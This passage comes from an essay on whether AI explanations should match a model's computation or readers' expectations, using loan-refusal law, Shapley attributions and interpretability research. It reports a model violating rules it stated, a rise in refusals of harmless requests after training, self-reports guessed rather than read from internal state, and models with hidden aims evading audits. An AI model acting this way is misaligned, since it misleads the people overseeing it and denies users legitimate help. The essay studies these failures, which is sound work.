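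That advice may be premature. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants ever found out the right answers. In most experiments they didn't. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the pair performed 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range included no benefit.

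Only 24 of the effect sizes involved both explanations and feedback, and no experiment in the collection assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments could have caused the result. The result still makes sense, because a reader who learns which answers were wrong can also learn which explanations to distrust.

Inexperienced readers may also have more to gain from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 online participants classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance.

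These results support the claim that an explanation's value depends on the task and the reader. They are much weaker evidence about whether explanations should match the computation or the intentions people expect, because the meta-analysis recorded whether people received an explanation but not whether it was faithful. Its average therefore combines accounts of the computation with plausible stories.

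### Interpretability for a purpose

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation, as in the experiment with Dallas and Austin, have been having the same argument about their own work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now chooses problems that it thinks matter for making highly capable AI go well, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", testable stand-ins for those problems.

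*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and inventing new ones only when those fail. It cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude recognises tests, where the simple method of pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction worked better than more complex techniques. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, similarly proposes judging research on models' internals by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field.

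Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the goal should still be to fully understand how networks work. He points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and rigorously faithful, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Another reply, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, suggests that ambitious work might one day guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and that pragmatic work probably could not change the situation as much.

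A reader commented on the DeepMind post that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for. This points to a more general limit of the decision-theoretic approach. Someone has to list the actions and states before calculating what an explanation is worth, and nobody can write that list for basic research. As an argument against judging explanations by their use, though, the comment is weaker than it looks, because plenty of theories that nobody could find a use for stayed useless.

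A method can do well on a proxy task without revealing anything about the mechanism. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging success by a chosen metric in this way. The disagreement is partly about how to divide a limited number of researchers, and a field can do both kinds of work. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side is right about something important but is missing something else.

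### Readers nobody planned for

People also use explanations later for purposes they weren't made for. Suppose the hospital's model marks the shadow to show the doctor where to look, and the mark goes into the patient's file. A year later, a lawyer reads the file to find out why the patient had a biopsy, and a developer collects a thousand such marks to check what the model relies on. If the model instead responds to signs of a portable X-ray machine, which staff use for the sickest patients, the mark may still have helped the doctor. But the developer will conclude that the model relies on shadows, and won't expect its predictions to change when the hospital buys new machines.

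Harding and colleagues offer a partial answer. A speaker who is unsure which decision a listener faces can weigh the possible decisions by their probability. For cases where nobody can list the decisions, they propose a general stand-in, the manipulation game. The listener faces a series of slightly different situations, chooses one thing to change in each, and scores a point whenever the change alters the outcome. An explanation helps the listener in this game if it identifies what the outcome depends on.

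If the outcome in the game is the X-ray model's output, the game reveals that the model relies on signs of the portable machine. A developer who believed an explanation that cited the shadow would edit out the shadow and see no change in the score, whereas removing the signs of the portable machine would change it. So the less a developer knows about who will read an explanation, the stronger the case for describing the internal causal process.

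Guo and colleagues deal with a narrower kind of uncertainty, about the stakes of a question that is already known. Doctors, for instance, may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a younger patient. Sometimes one explanation is at least as valuable as another whatever the stakes, so nobody needs to know the exact use. Often, though, each is better for some uses. The comparison also works only for information about the same question, so it can't rank a mark that helps diagnose the patient against an account that helps diagnose the model.

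Even when everyone knows who the readers are, their uses can conflict, so saying that the use should decide doesn't settle whose use it should be. An insurer that pays for biopsies might set ε at 0.5 while the patient sets it at 0.1, and information that is valuable at one setting can be worthless at the other. Harding and colleagues assume a speaker who wants only to help the listener, but a company explaining its own model may also want to avoid complaints.

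### Useful and false

The experiment with hotel reviews also tested highlights on random words. These still raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for the real highlights, and the margins of error overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully, but the reanalysis doesn't establish why it helped.

The random highlights gave no information about why the classifier called a review fake, but they would be a fairly good explanation if better decisions were all that mattered. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. If they are right, whether a reader finds an explanation helpful can't affect how well it fits the model.

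A defender of the argument from use could reply that random highlights don't deserve to be called an explanation. That seems right, but the reason to exclude them is that they are false about the classifier, and this reason doesn't come from their use. The defender would therefore be conceding that use alone doesn't decide what an explanation should match. Harding and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a real cause from the start, so their theory supports the argument's premises but not its conclusion.

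The tenant with the contract is still an exception. She can benefit from a highlight that had no causal role in the model's decision, because she can check the clause herself. But the helpful information is that clause 12 deals with cleaning fees. "Look at clause 12" would help her as much as "the model decided this because of clause 12", without making a claim about the computation that could be false.

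### When the question is about the model

For some purposes, a false account of the computation is useless. Guo and colleagues include one such purpose, auditing a model for a problem in its training. They trained one model on online comments that included toxic ones and another on comments without them. The auditor had to identify which model it was examining, using a piece of text and a list of the features most active inside the model.

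In this decision, the state of the world is a fact about the model, which changes what an explanation can add. The mark on the X-ray was redundant because it came from information the ideal doctor already had. An auditor who has only a model's input and output doesn't have its internal state, and two models can give the same output for different reasons. A faithful account of that internal state can therefore give even an ideal reasoner new information, while an invented account provides no such evidence, however sensible it sounds.

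In the experiment, three features provided nearly all the available information. The auditor's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 points with five features, so it left most of that information unused. The auditor was a language model standing in for a person, and people might do better or worse.

A search for hidden aims, like debugging or a dispute, requires a causally accurate explanation. An explanation that only matches the intentions developers expect could reassure them even when the model has a hidden aim.

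### Can one scale measure both?

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, argue that an explanation is accountable both to the system's causal story and to the world of work, where people have to judge, justify and act. They call these "incommensurate accountability targets", meaning that no common scale can measure both. An explanation that meets only one will predictably do badly on the other.

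Naveed and colleagues argue for their claim about incommensurate targets, but their experiment doesn't test it. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then had ChatGPT classify reviews and explain its verdicts in the terms those people used. When 166 other people compared these explanations with highlighted words, they strongly preferred the ones in ordinary language. Satisfaction averaged 1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that the ordinary language was much better. But the highlights came from a different classifier, and Naveed and colleagues didn't check whether either kind of explanation was faithful or led to better decisions.

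Guo and colleagues' method suggests that, for any one decision with an agreed utility, both kinds of information can be valued by how much they improve the decision. A shopper who only wants to avoid a bad kettle could compare them this way. The difficulty returns for a moderator who has to remove fake reviews and defend each removal to the seller. She needs to know what the classifier responded to and also needs a reason the seller can assess, but nobody has set how much of a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other.

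Naveed and colleagues respond by proposing separate tests of how well an explanation fits the model and how well it fits the evidence in the world. An explanation could pass both. Suppose the moderator is told that the classifier reacted to a sentence that also appears in forty other reviews, and that copied sentences are a common sign of fakes. She can test the first claim by rewording the sentence and running the classifier again, and the second by checking how many reviews with copied sentences turned out to be fake.

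## What should the explanation of a refused loan match?

Much like the moderator, a lender that refuses a loan has to explain what its model responded to, and the applicant wants to act on the explanation. US law has required such explanations since the 1970s, and the law's purposes are on record, so a refused loan is a good case for finding out how far a stated purpose determines what an explanation should match.

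### Principal reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the principal reasons, or tell them they can ask for the reasons, in what lenders call an adverse action notice. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

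The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the rule. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to write "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons. According to the copy that CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender whose real reason isn't on the list can't just tick the closest one.

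The reasons must also come from the step that led to the refusal. Some lenders score an application and then have an employee review it. If it passes the scoring but the employee turns it down, the reasons must be ones the employee considered. A different law requires the lender to disclose the main factors behind the applicant's credit score, but repeating those factors isn't enough. As with the email that went to the junk folder, the biggest influence on a score may not have decided the outcome.

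The rule requires reasons that match the internal process that caused the refusal, however odd they sound, but it requires very little detail. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

### What the notice is for

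Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes in the law's history. One is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain their refusals will be less willing to refuse people because of their race or sex. That only works if the reasons lenders give are true, since otherwise a lender could refuse a woman because she was a woman and write "insufficient income".

The other purpose is to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their chances or correct a mistake in their records. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, which gives a recent change of job and too much existing debt as examples.

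In 2022, the CFPB stated that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty as other lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing a loan. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much other guidance. In April 2026, it published a final rule that took effect on July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts credit programs for particular groups. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, thinks it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law.

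Shanklin and colleagues confirm that none of this removed the duty to give reasons. The notice was never much use for detecting unequal results, because each applicant sees only one case. Someone who reads "length of credit history" can't tell whether the model refuses more women than men for that reason.

### Sharing out the difference

Lenders used to be able to pick the principal reasons fairly easily, because a traditional scorecard gives the applicant separate points for each factor. The CFPB suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants, and naming the factors with the biggest shortfalls. It also accepts other methods that give similar results. Many newer models have no separate points to compare, because the effect of one factor depends on the others.

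Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for such models, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a model that predicts how likely an applicant is to default. The procedure works like this:

1. Choose a reference, meaning a set of values that the model would approve.
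2. Subtract the reference's score from the refused applicant's score.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, recording how much each switch changes the score.
4. Do this in every possible order and average the changes for each factor.

The lender then names the factors with the largest averages. These averages are Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. They always add up to the whole difference in score. With only two factors, the first one's share is

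Share = ½ × {[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]}

Here f is the score, D₁ and D₂ are the declined applicant's values, and A₁ and A₂ are the approved reference's values. The first square bracket is the effect of switching factor 1 when factor 2 already has the applicant's value, and the second is the effect when factor 2 still has the reference's value. On a scorecard that simply adds up points, these two effects are equal, and the procedure gives the same answer as comparing points.

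Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with a model that refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 25 percent. The model predicted a 29.4 percent chance of default for one refused applicant and 1.6 percent for the reference. The score is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default), so the applicant scored −0.88 and the reference −4.12. A short credit history accounted for 59 percent of the 3.24 difference, and credit inquiries (lenders' checks when someone applies for credit) accounted for 36 percent.

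But the 25 percent threshold corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, so this applicant missed approval by only 0.22. The procedure explained a difference almost fifteen times as large because it compared the applicant with a reference much safer than approval required. Inquiries contributed 1.17, so fewer inquiries would probably have been enough for approval. The top reason would still be the short history, which the applicant can change only by waiting.

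### Four factors, two reasons

Shanklin and colleagues use a made-up applicant to show a different problem. A short credit history and high utilization (using a large share of her available credit) raise her log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and inquiries add 2.5.

If the procedure switches the history first, nothing changes until it also switches utilization, which then gets credit for all 4. If it switches utilization first, the history gets all 4. Each factor therefore averages 2.

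| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A lender that gives two reasons will name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the history or the utilization would help the applicant more than correcting either of those. Suppose she needs a fall of 3.5 to be approved. She could get the loan just by paying down her credit card, but the notice wouldn't mention it. And if the high utilization were a mistake in her records, she would have no reason to check it.

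The most useful pair of factors for her to correct is missed payments and either the history or the utilization, which would lower her log-odds by 7. The alternative of ranking factors by the right-hand column would lead the lender to name the history and the utilization, and correcting both would lower her log-odds by 4, no more than correcting one.

Shanklin and colleagues describe another case where ranking by single corrections fails: a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shapley values would divide it between them.

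The choice depends on what makes a reason "principal". Shapley values suit someone who thinks a principal reason is one with the largest share of responsibility for the difference in score, but someone who thinks the notice should point to the most useful corrections has grounds to object to them. The official interpretation forbids leaving out any principal reason, but it gives no method for counting factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the educational purpose counts against the Shapley ranking in cases like this one, but they don't supply a rule to replace it.

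If the model uses only four factors, the lender could name them all and still follow the CFPB's advice. The problem is worse for a model with twenty. But even a notice that lists all four reasons could leave out that two of them matter only together.

### Compared with whom?

The choice of reference can change the answer as much as the treatment of shared effects can. Nair and colleagues mention several options, including an applicant with typical values, the closest point at which the model would approve the loan, and the closest such point that the applicant could reach by changing only some factors. Their own example uses the 75th percentile of each factor. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) describes a newer method, COACH, which picks a real case that the model accepts by a small margin, preferably one similar to the applicant.

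Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with a reference close to the approval threshold. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and a comparison with somebody far above the threshold doesn't show where the applicant fell short. One of the methods the CFPB suggests also compares applicants with people who only just passed.

Even when a refused applicant is compared only with applicants who just passed, the explanation can still depend on which of them are used. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated refusals and explained each one twice, once using 50 of these applicants chosen at random and once using the 50 that the model treated most like the refused applicant. The main reason changed for 32 percent of refusals. When they kept the comparison applicants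 the same but replaced the model with the true formula for risk in their simulation, the main reason changed for only about 7 percent.

They describe in detail one applicant, chosen because the change was unusually large. The applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of a credit limit of about $31,000.

| | Random applicants who just passed | Similar applicants who just passed |
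|---|---|---|
| Had missed payments | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilization | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card balance and limit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of length of history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Compared with the random group, the applicant stands out for missed payments but has ordinary credit use. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, so compared with them the applicant stands out for heavy credit use. Both explanations are accurate about the same model and applicant.

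The similar group seems more useful to applicants who want to improve, since it shows what people with comparable problems did differently. But using it could defeat the notice's other purpose, which is to expose discrimination. A factor contributes nothing when the applicant and the reference have the same value for it, so a lender that compared refused women only with approved women would never find that sex was a reason. The same would happen with a stand-in for sex, such as the netball club on a CV. To detect discrimination, the lender should use a reference that differs from the applicant in any factor the lender might be hiding.

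The table also contains an accurate reason that would almost certainly mislead. With the random group, the only factor besides missed payments that counts against the applicant is the length of their credit history. Their oldest account is more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that, for people who use a lot of their credit, a longer history means more risk. The lender could truthfully give "length of credit history" as a reason without saying whether the history was too long or too short, and nearly anyone would assume it was too short.

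Aligned faithfulness should rule out this kind of failure. Nair and colleagues would prevent it by training the model so that a longer history can never raise the predicted risk.

### The European version

European law puts less emphasis on individual factors and more on whether people can understand the answer. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

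The court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

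"Actually applied" rules out an invented rationale, and "intelligible" rules out anything like the graphs with millions of connections that researchers draw for language models. The court's suggestion also favours a different answer from the Shapley ranking. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the applicant would learn from an explanation based on changing the data that lower utilization alone would reduce her log-odds by 4. This kind of explanation would miss a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad, unless somebody changed both at once, as with the spam filter.

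Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, even if a person made the final decision. The act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use.

It is unclear whether refused borrowers can use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. Under the amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the act applies from August 2, 2026, with some exceptions. Article 86 isn't one of them, so it already applies. But the exceptions cover most of the rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. For credit assessment, the National Law Review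 reports that these rules will apply from December 2, 2027. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. In the meantime, someone whose refusal was fully automated can rely on the court's ruling.

### How much can the lender leave out?

Lenders also have to decide how finely to divide the factors. Nair and colleagues combined ten factors into five because several measured nearly the same thing, such as inquiries over 12 months and over 24. Sudjianto and Burakov treated a person's card balance, credit limit and utilization as a single factor. Utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would create an impossible record.

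The combined factor helps the applicant less. "Use of credit cards" might mean that her balance is too high, which she can do something about, or that her limit is too low, which is mostly up to her bank. She would also need to know which figure to check for mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues' educational purpose is a reason to be specific, but dividing the factor further means running the model on applicants who could not exist.

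The purposes of the notice rule out many explanations. A lender can't give a reason its model never used, however sensible, and it would struggle to defend comparing an applicant with someone far safer than the people it approves. But two lenders could run the same model on the same applicant, compare her with people who had only just passed, and name different reasons. One might take an effect that several factors produce together and divide it equally among them, while the other reports what correcting one factor alone would achieve. Neither would be wrong about the model, and US and European law don't clearly determine which answer she should get.

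## What can be done when the two targets diverge?

A lender with two accurate explanations can choose between them. At the housing office, the explanation staff would accept is false, and the true one, the missing full stop, makes no sense to them. The developers could change the model so that a sensible explanation becomes true, or train it to list the input features that affect its output. They could also leave the model alone and change what the staff expect, or give the staff a simplified explanation and say what it leaves out.

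### Build a model that people can follow

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. She pointed out that a separate explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. A traditional credit scorecard needs no separate explanation because it computes the score by adding up the points it shows. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are meaningful facts such as a person's age or number of missed payments.

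Nobody knows how to write a scorecard that produces fluent text. Madsen and colleagues instead put something like a scorecard at the end of a neural network, in a language model called Steerling-8B. Just before the model chooses a token, it has to rewrite its internal state as a sum of concepts. More than 33,000 of these have names, such as "academic and commercial publishing", which the model learned from labelled training text. It developed many others without labels, to represent whatever the named concepts missed. The last step only multiplies and adds, so the score for each possible token is exactly

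Score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

After the final stage of training, the named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 89 percent of the output by this kind of sum. The named concepts' share could be much smaller. For example, if the named concepts contributed 2 points to a score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, all the concepts together would account for 8/9 of the score, or 89 percent, but the named ones would account for only 2/9, or about 22 percent.

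The names given to concepts can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict what happens when an engineer turns the concept down, but someone reading it for a job application would see "sports" and not suspect that gender may have played a part.

To test whether people recognise the concepts, the researchers showed nine annotators lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses and called the list incoherent in 17 percent. The lists came from the labelled text, so the study tested the library of concepts, not the finished model. For the finished model, the researchers had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.8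 out of 5.

It is hard to say how much the design reduces capability. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0 for Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on another set of benchmarks and Llama 3 averaged 55.4. But Llama 3 was trained with far more computing power, so the design may explain only part of the gap. Madsen and colleagues also trained small models with and without the concept layer, and found that the layer made them slightly worse at predicting text, by an amount that did not grow with scale. This comparison is better evidence of the design's effect, but it did not test how well the models follow instructions, where the gap with Llama 3 is large.

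The concept layer covers only the last step. How the network got from the text to the concepts is as obscure as in any other model, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. If someone asked such a model to add 36 and 59, the layer might show that a concept for arithmetic raised the score of the right answer, but it presumably wouldn't show how the model worked out the sum. As with predict-select-verify, readers may assume that the design guarantees more about the explanation than it does.

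### Make the behavior fit the explanation

Developers can also train a network to behave as its explanations describe, without changing its design. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to state a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately gave it requests of that type. Before this training, the model's responses often violated the rule it had stated. For example, it stated that it would not produce discriminatory content, but then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers.

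A jury of language models, each applying a different ethical theory, scored whether the responses followed the rule, and training rewarded those that did. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful response fell from 15 to 0.5 percent, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1 to 10 percent.

Changing a model's behavior to match its explanation seems right for a safety rule. If a model says that it won't help with discrimination and then does, most people would want the developers to correct the behavior rather than the statement. The same approach would be odd for arithmetic. If Claude says that it carries the 1, forcing it to do so would make its explanation true but might make its sums worse. Pres and colleagues accept that their method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

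The training did not make the rules more useful to an outside observer, who predicted the model's responses to borderline requests less accurately with the rules than without them. The rules were still vague, so the model had learned to satisfy its own jury's reading of them, which other readers didn't necessarily share.

### Train the explanation to fit the model

Pres and colleagues also trained in the other direction, leaving the responses unchanged and rewarding rules that agreed with them. The normalized simulatability gain, which measures how much of the gap to perfect prediction an explanation closes, rose from −9 percent to 81 percent. They then had a different model use the rules to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36 percent of them before the training and 92 percent after.

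The researchers had to work to get informative rules. Without intervention, training tended to produce a model that claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is consistent with nearly any behavior. They therefore asked for rules that specified what the model would refuse, what it would provide, and under what conditions. The mixed jury also helped, because jurors with different ethical views disagree about vague rules.

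A rule like this can predict every refusal without describing how the model arrives at it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can learn to describe the computation itself. The researchers ran thousands of interventions on a model, then trained a copy of it to describe the effect of each one in words. In one task, the copy had to say whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer, and to what. Qwen3-8B got this completely right 83.4 percent of the time after training, compared with 8.9 percent before. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen scored 58.1 percent. Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting the effect of changing one of Qwen's activations, at 64 percent versus 54 percent.

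The 25-point advantage on hints is far larger than the one Mayne and colleagues found when they swapped explanations between models, but it may not come from anything like introspection. In a third task, describing what activates a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did no better. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how closely the explaining model's activations resemble those of the model being explained.

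In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and trained a small adapter that adjusts an activation before the model describes it. The simplest adapter has one more adjustable number than the activation has entries. With it, a model could name the link between the steps of a two-step question when neither the question nor the answer mentioned that link. In the Dallas example, the link would be Texas.

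### Is the model reading its own state?

A model's reports can be accurate without being based on the thing they describe. Similarly, someone could report an outdoor thermometer's reading quite well from the date and the look of the sky, and nobody would notice that they weren't reading the thermometer until someone heated the bulb with a match.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to report how active one of their own neurons was at a particular word. The reports were very accurate on ordinary text. The researchers then set the neuron to a different value while the model was running. For neurons in late layers, the reports mostly did not reflect the change, so the model must have been guessing the value from the surrounding text, which the researchers call causal bypass. But for some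 neurons near the start of the network, the reports followed the new values closely.

To fix this, they set the neuron to random values during training as well, and rewarded the model for reporting those values. The model could no longer infer the answer from the text, so it had to use the neuron. This solved most of the problem and also made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the ability did not carry over to neurons or layers the model hadn't trained on.

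Simple tests of self-report can credit a model with noticing something when it has only become more likely to say yes. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) added a concept to small models' activations and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. The models said yes more often, but they did the same on an unrelated question whose correct answer was no, and the two rates rose almost perfectly together. The researchers therefore asked the models which sentence the added concept affected, and training on that task improved 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

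Training can also make explanations outdated, since it changes the model they describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that some outdated training labels are tolerable. In its tests on Qwen3-8B, explanations continued to match the model's current behavior as long as about 70 percent of the training labels still did. At 60 percent or less, the explanations no longer matched either the current model or the original one.

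How well training a model to report on itself generalizes probably depends on what it has to report. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that models could report how heavily they had weighed different attributes in a decision, and that training them on this also improved their reports about other complex decisions. The ability to report a neuron's value doesn't transfer, perhaps because that value, unlike these weights, doesn't show up in the pattern of a model's choices.

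So developers can train models to report accurately on things that can already be measured. Asking a model for a report is quicker than running an experiment, but someone still has to run enough experiments to provide the training data and check the reports. Li and colleagues recommend validating such reports with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

### Change what readers expect

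Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to handle people's habit of treating AI as if it had a human mind. Developers can adapt to the habit by designing the AI around what people will assume. They can control it by communicating what the AI can and can't do. Or they can remove it by explaining the AI without reference to a mind, as an engineer explains how a plane flies.

At the housing office, adapting would mean retraining the model until it actually responds to gas leaks and babies who are cold. Controlling the habit would mean telling staff that the model reacts to patterns in the text, including punctuation, and doesn't work out how dangerous a situation is. To remove the habit, the developers might present the model as a formula that turns an email into a number.

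People can easily confuse adapting an AI to their expectations with adapting only its explanations. Naveed and colleagues adapted only the explanations when they had ChatGPT explain its verdicts on reviews by citing signs that people look for, such as first-hand detail and believable emotion. If the verdicts don't depend on first-hand detail, an explanation that cites it reinforces the false expectation that they do.

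There is little direct evidence for any of the three methods. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing how human a robot seemed, partly by having it apologise or act indifferent, affected people's trust. This shows that presentation can affect trust, but trust can rise or fall without becoming more accurate. Nobody seems to have compared the three methods by how well people can predict the system afterwards.

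Design can correct some misreadings. Bar charts, for example, stopped people from overrating long words. But even the students in Ehsan and colleagues' study, who knew about AI, favoured the robot that gave human-sounding reasons, so a one-line disclaimer probably won't remove the habit of reading intentions into AI. Removing it completely would also deprive people of a quick way to predict systems such as chess programs.

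### Simplify, and say so

Rudin's objection that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere would also apply to much of science. Physics teachers ignore friction, and economists assume perfectly informed buyers. Philosophers call these deliberate falsehoods idealizations. The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that explanations of AI can work in the same way. An explanation of an opaque model is a simplified representation of it, and can give real understanding while misrepresenting some details.

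Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, considers when this excuse applies. In her view, an explanation can be acceptable despite containing falsehoods, but calling them idealizations isn't enough to justify them. Each distortion needs to be checked to see whether it serves the explanation's purpose or deceives its reader. In 2024 she concluded that leading methods of feature attribution and counterfactual explanation had not yet passed this test.

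Ignoring friction in a physics class is an acceptable simplification. It does little harm for a steel ball on a smooth ramp, the pupils know that the teacher has done it, and anyone who needs the friction can put it back. The same omission would be dangerous in a manual on braking distances. Similarly, the explanation that Claude goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin leaves out a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. That is a fair simplification for someone who wants to know whether language models ever reason in steps, but not for an engineer who plans to stop Claude from answering "Austin" by blocking the Texas step.

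Oh and Jin draw a distinction, taken from Sullivan's earlier work, that helps with explanations that are false throughout. A how-possibly explanation describes how something could have come about, and a how-actually explanation describes how it did. Oh and Jin apply this to scientific claims about the world, but it works just as well for claims about a model. Carrying the 1 is a good account of how someone could get 95 from 36 and 59, but it becomes deceptive when Claude presents it as what Claude did.

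### A procedure

These remedies suggest a way to deal with a particular explanation:

1. Write down what the explanation claims, in a sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. Name the decision that the reader will use it for.
3. Test the claim by intervention, changing whatever it says mattered and checking that the output changes as it predicts.
4. Ask readers what they now expect the model to do in new cases, including some chosen to catch likely misunderstandings, and compare their answers with what it does.
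5. Revise the explanation, label it or withhold it.

The first step is to write down what the explanation claims, because a highlight or a score doesn't state a definite claim. Which errors matter depends on the decision the explanation will inform. Testing whether the claim is true and testing how readers understand it catch different faults. For example, "length of credit history" was a true reason for refusing a loan, but it would have failed the test with readers.

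Revising can mean rewriting the explanation or changing the model. Labeling makes sense when an explanation is true only within limits, or when nobody has managed to test it. Withholding makes sense when a claim is false and the reader would act on it. Nobody has tested whether following all five steps leads to better decisions than following one or two.

### The same sum for three readers

In Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, it carried the 1, but researchers found that it made a rough estimate and calculated the last digit separately. This explanation should be treated differently depending on who is reading it.

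A pupil who wants to learn to add needs a method to use on the next sum, so the reader test is whether the pupil can then work out that 47 + 38 is 85. If Claude explains the method by saying "I carried the 1", only the claim about Claude is false. Changing the wording to "you can carry the 1" keeps the method and makes no claim about Claude's computation. Telling a seven-year-old about the estimate Claude used would be more faithful, but would probably spoil the lesson.

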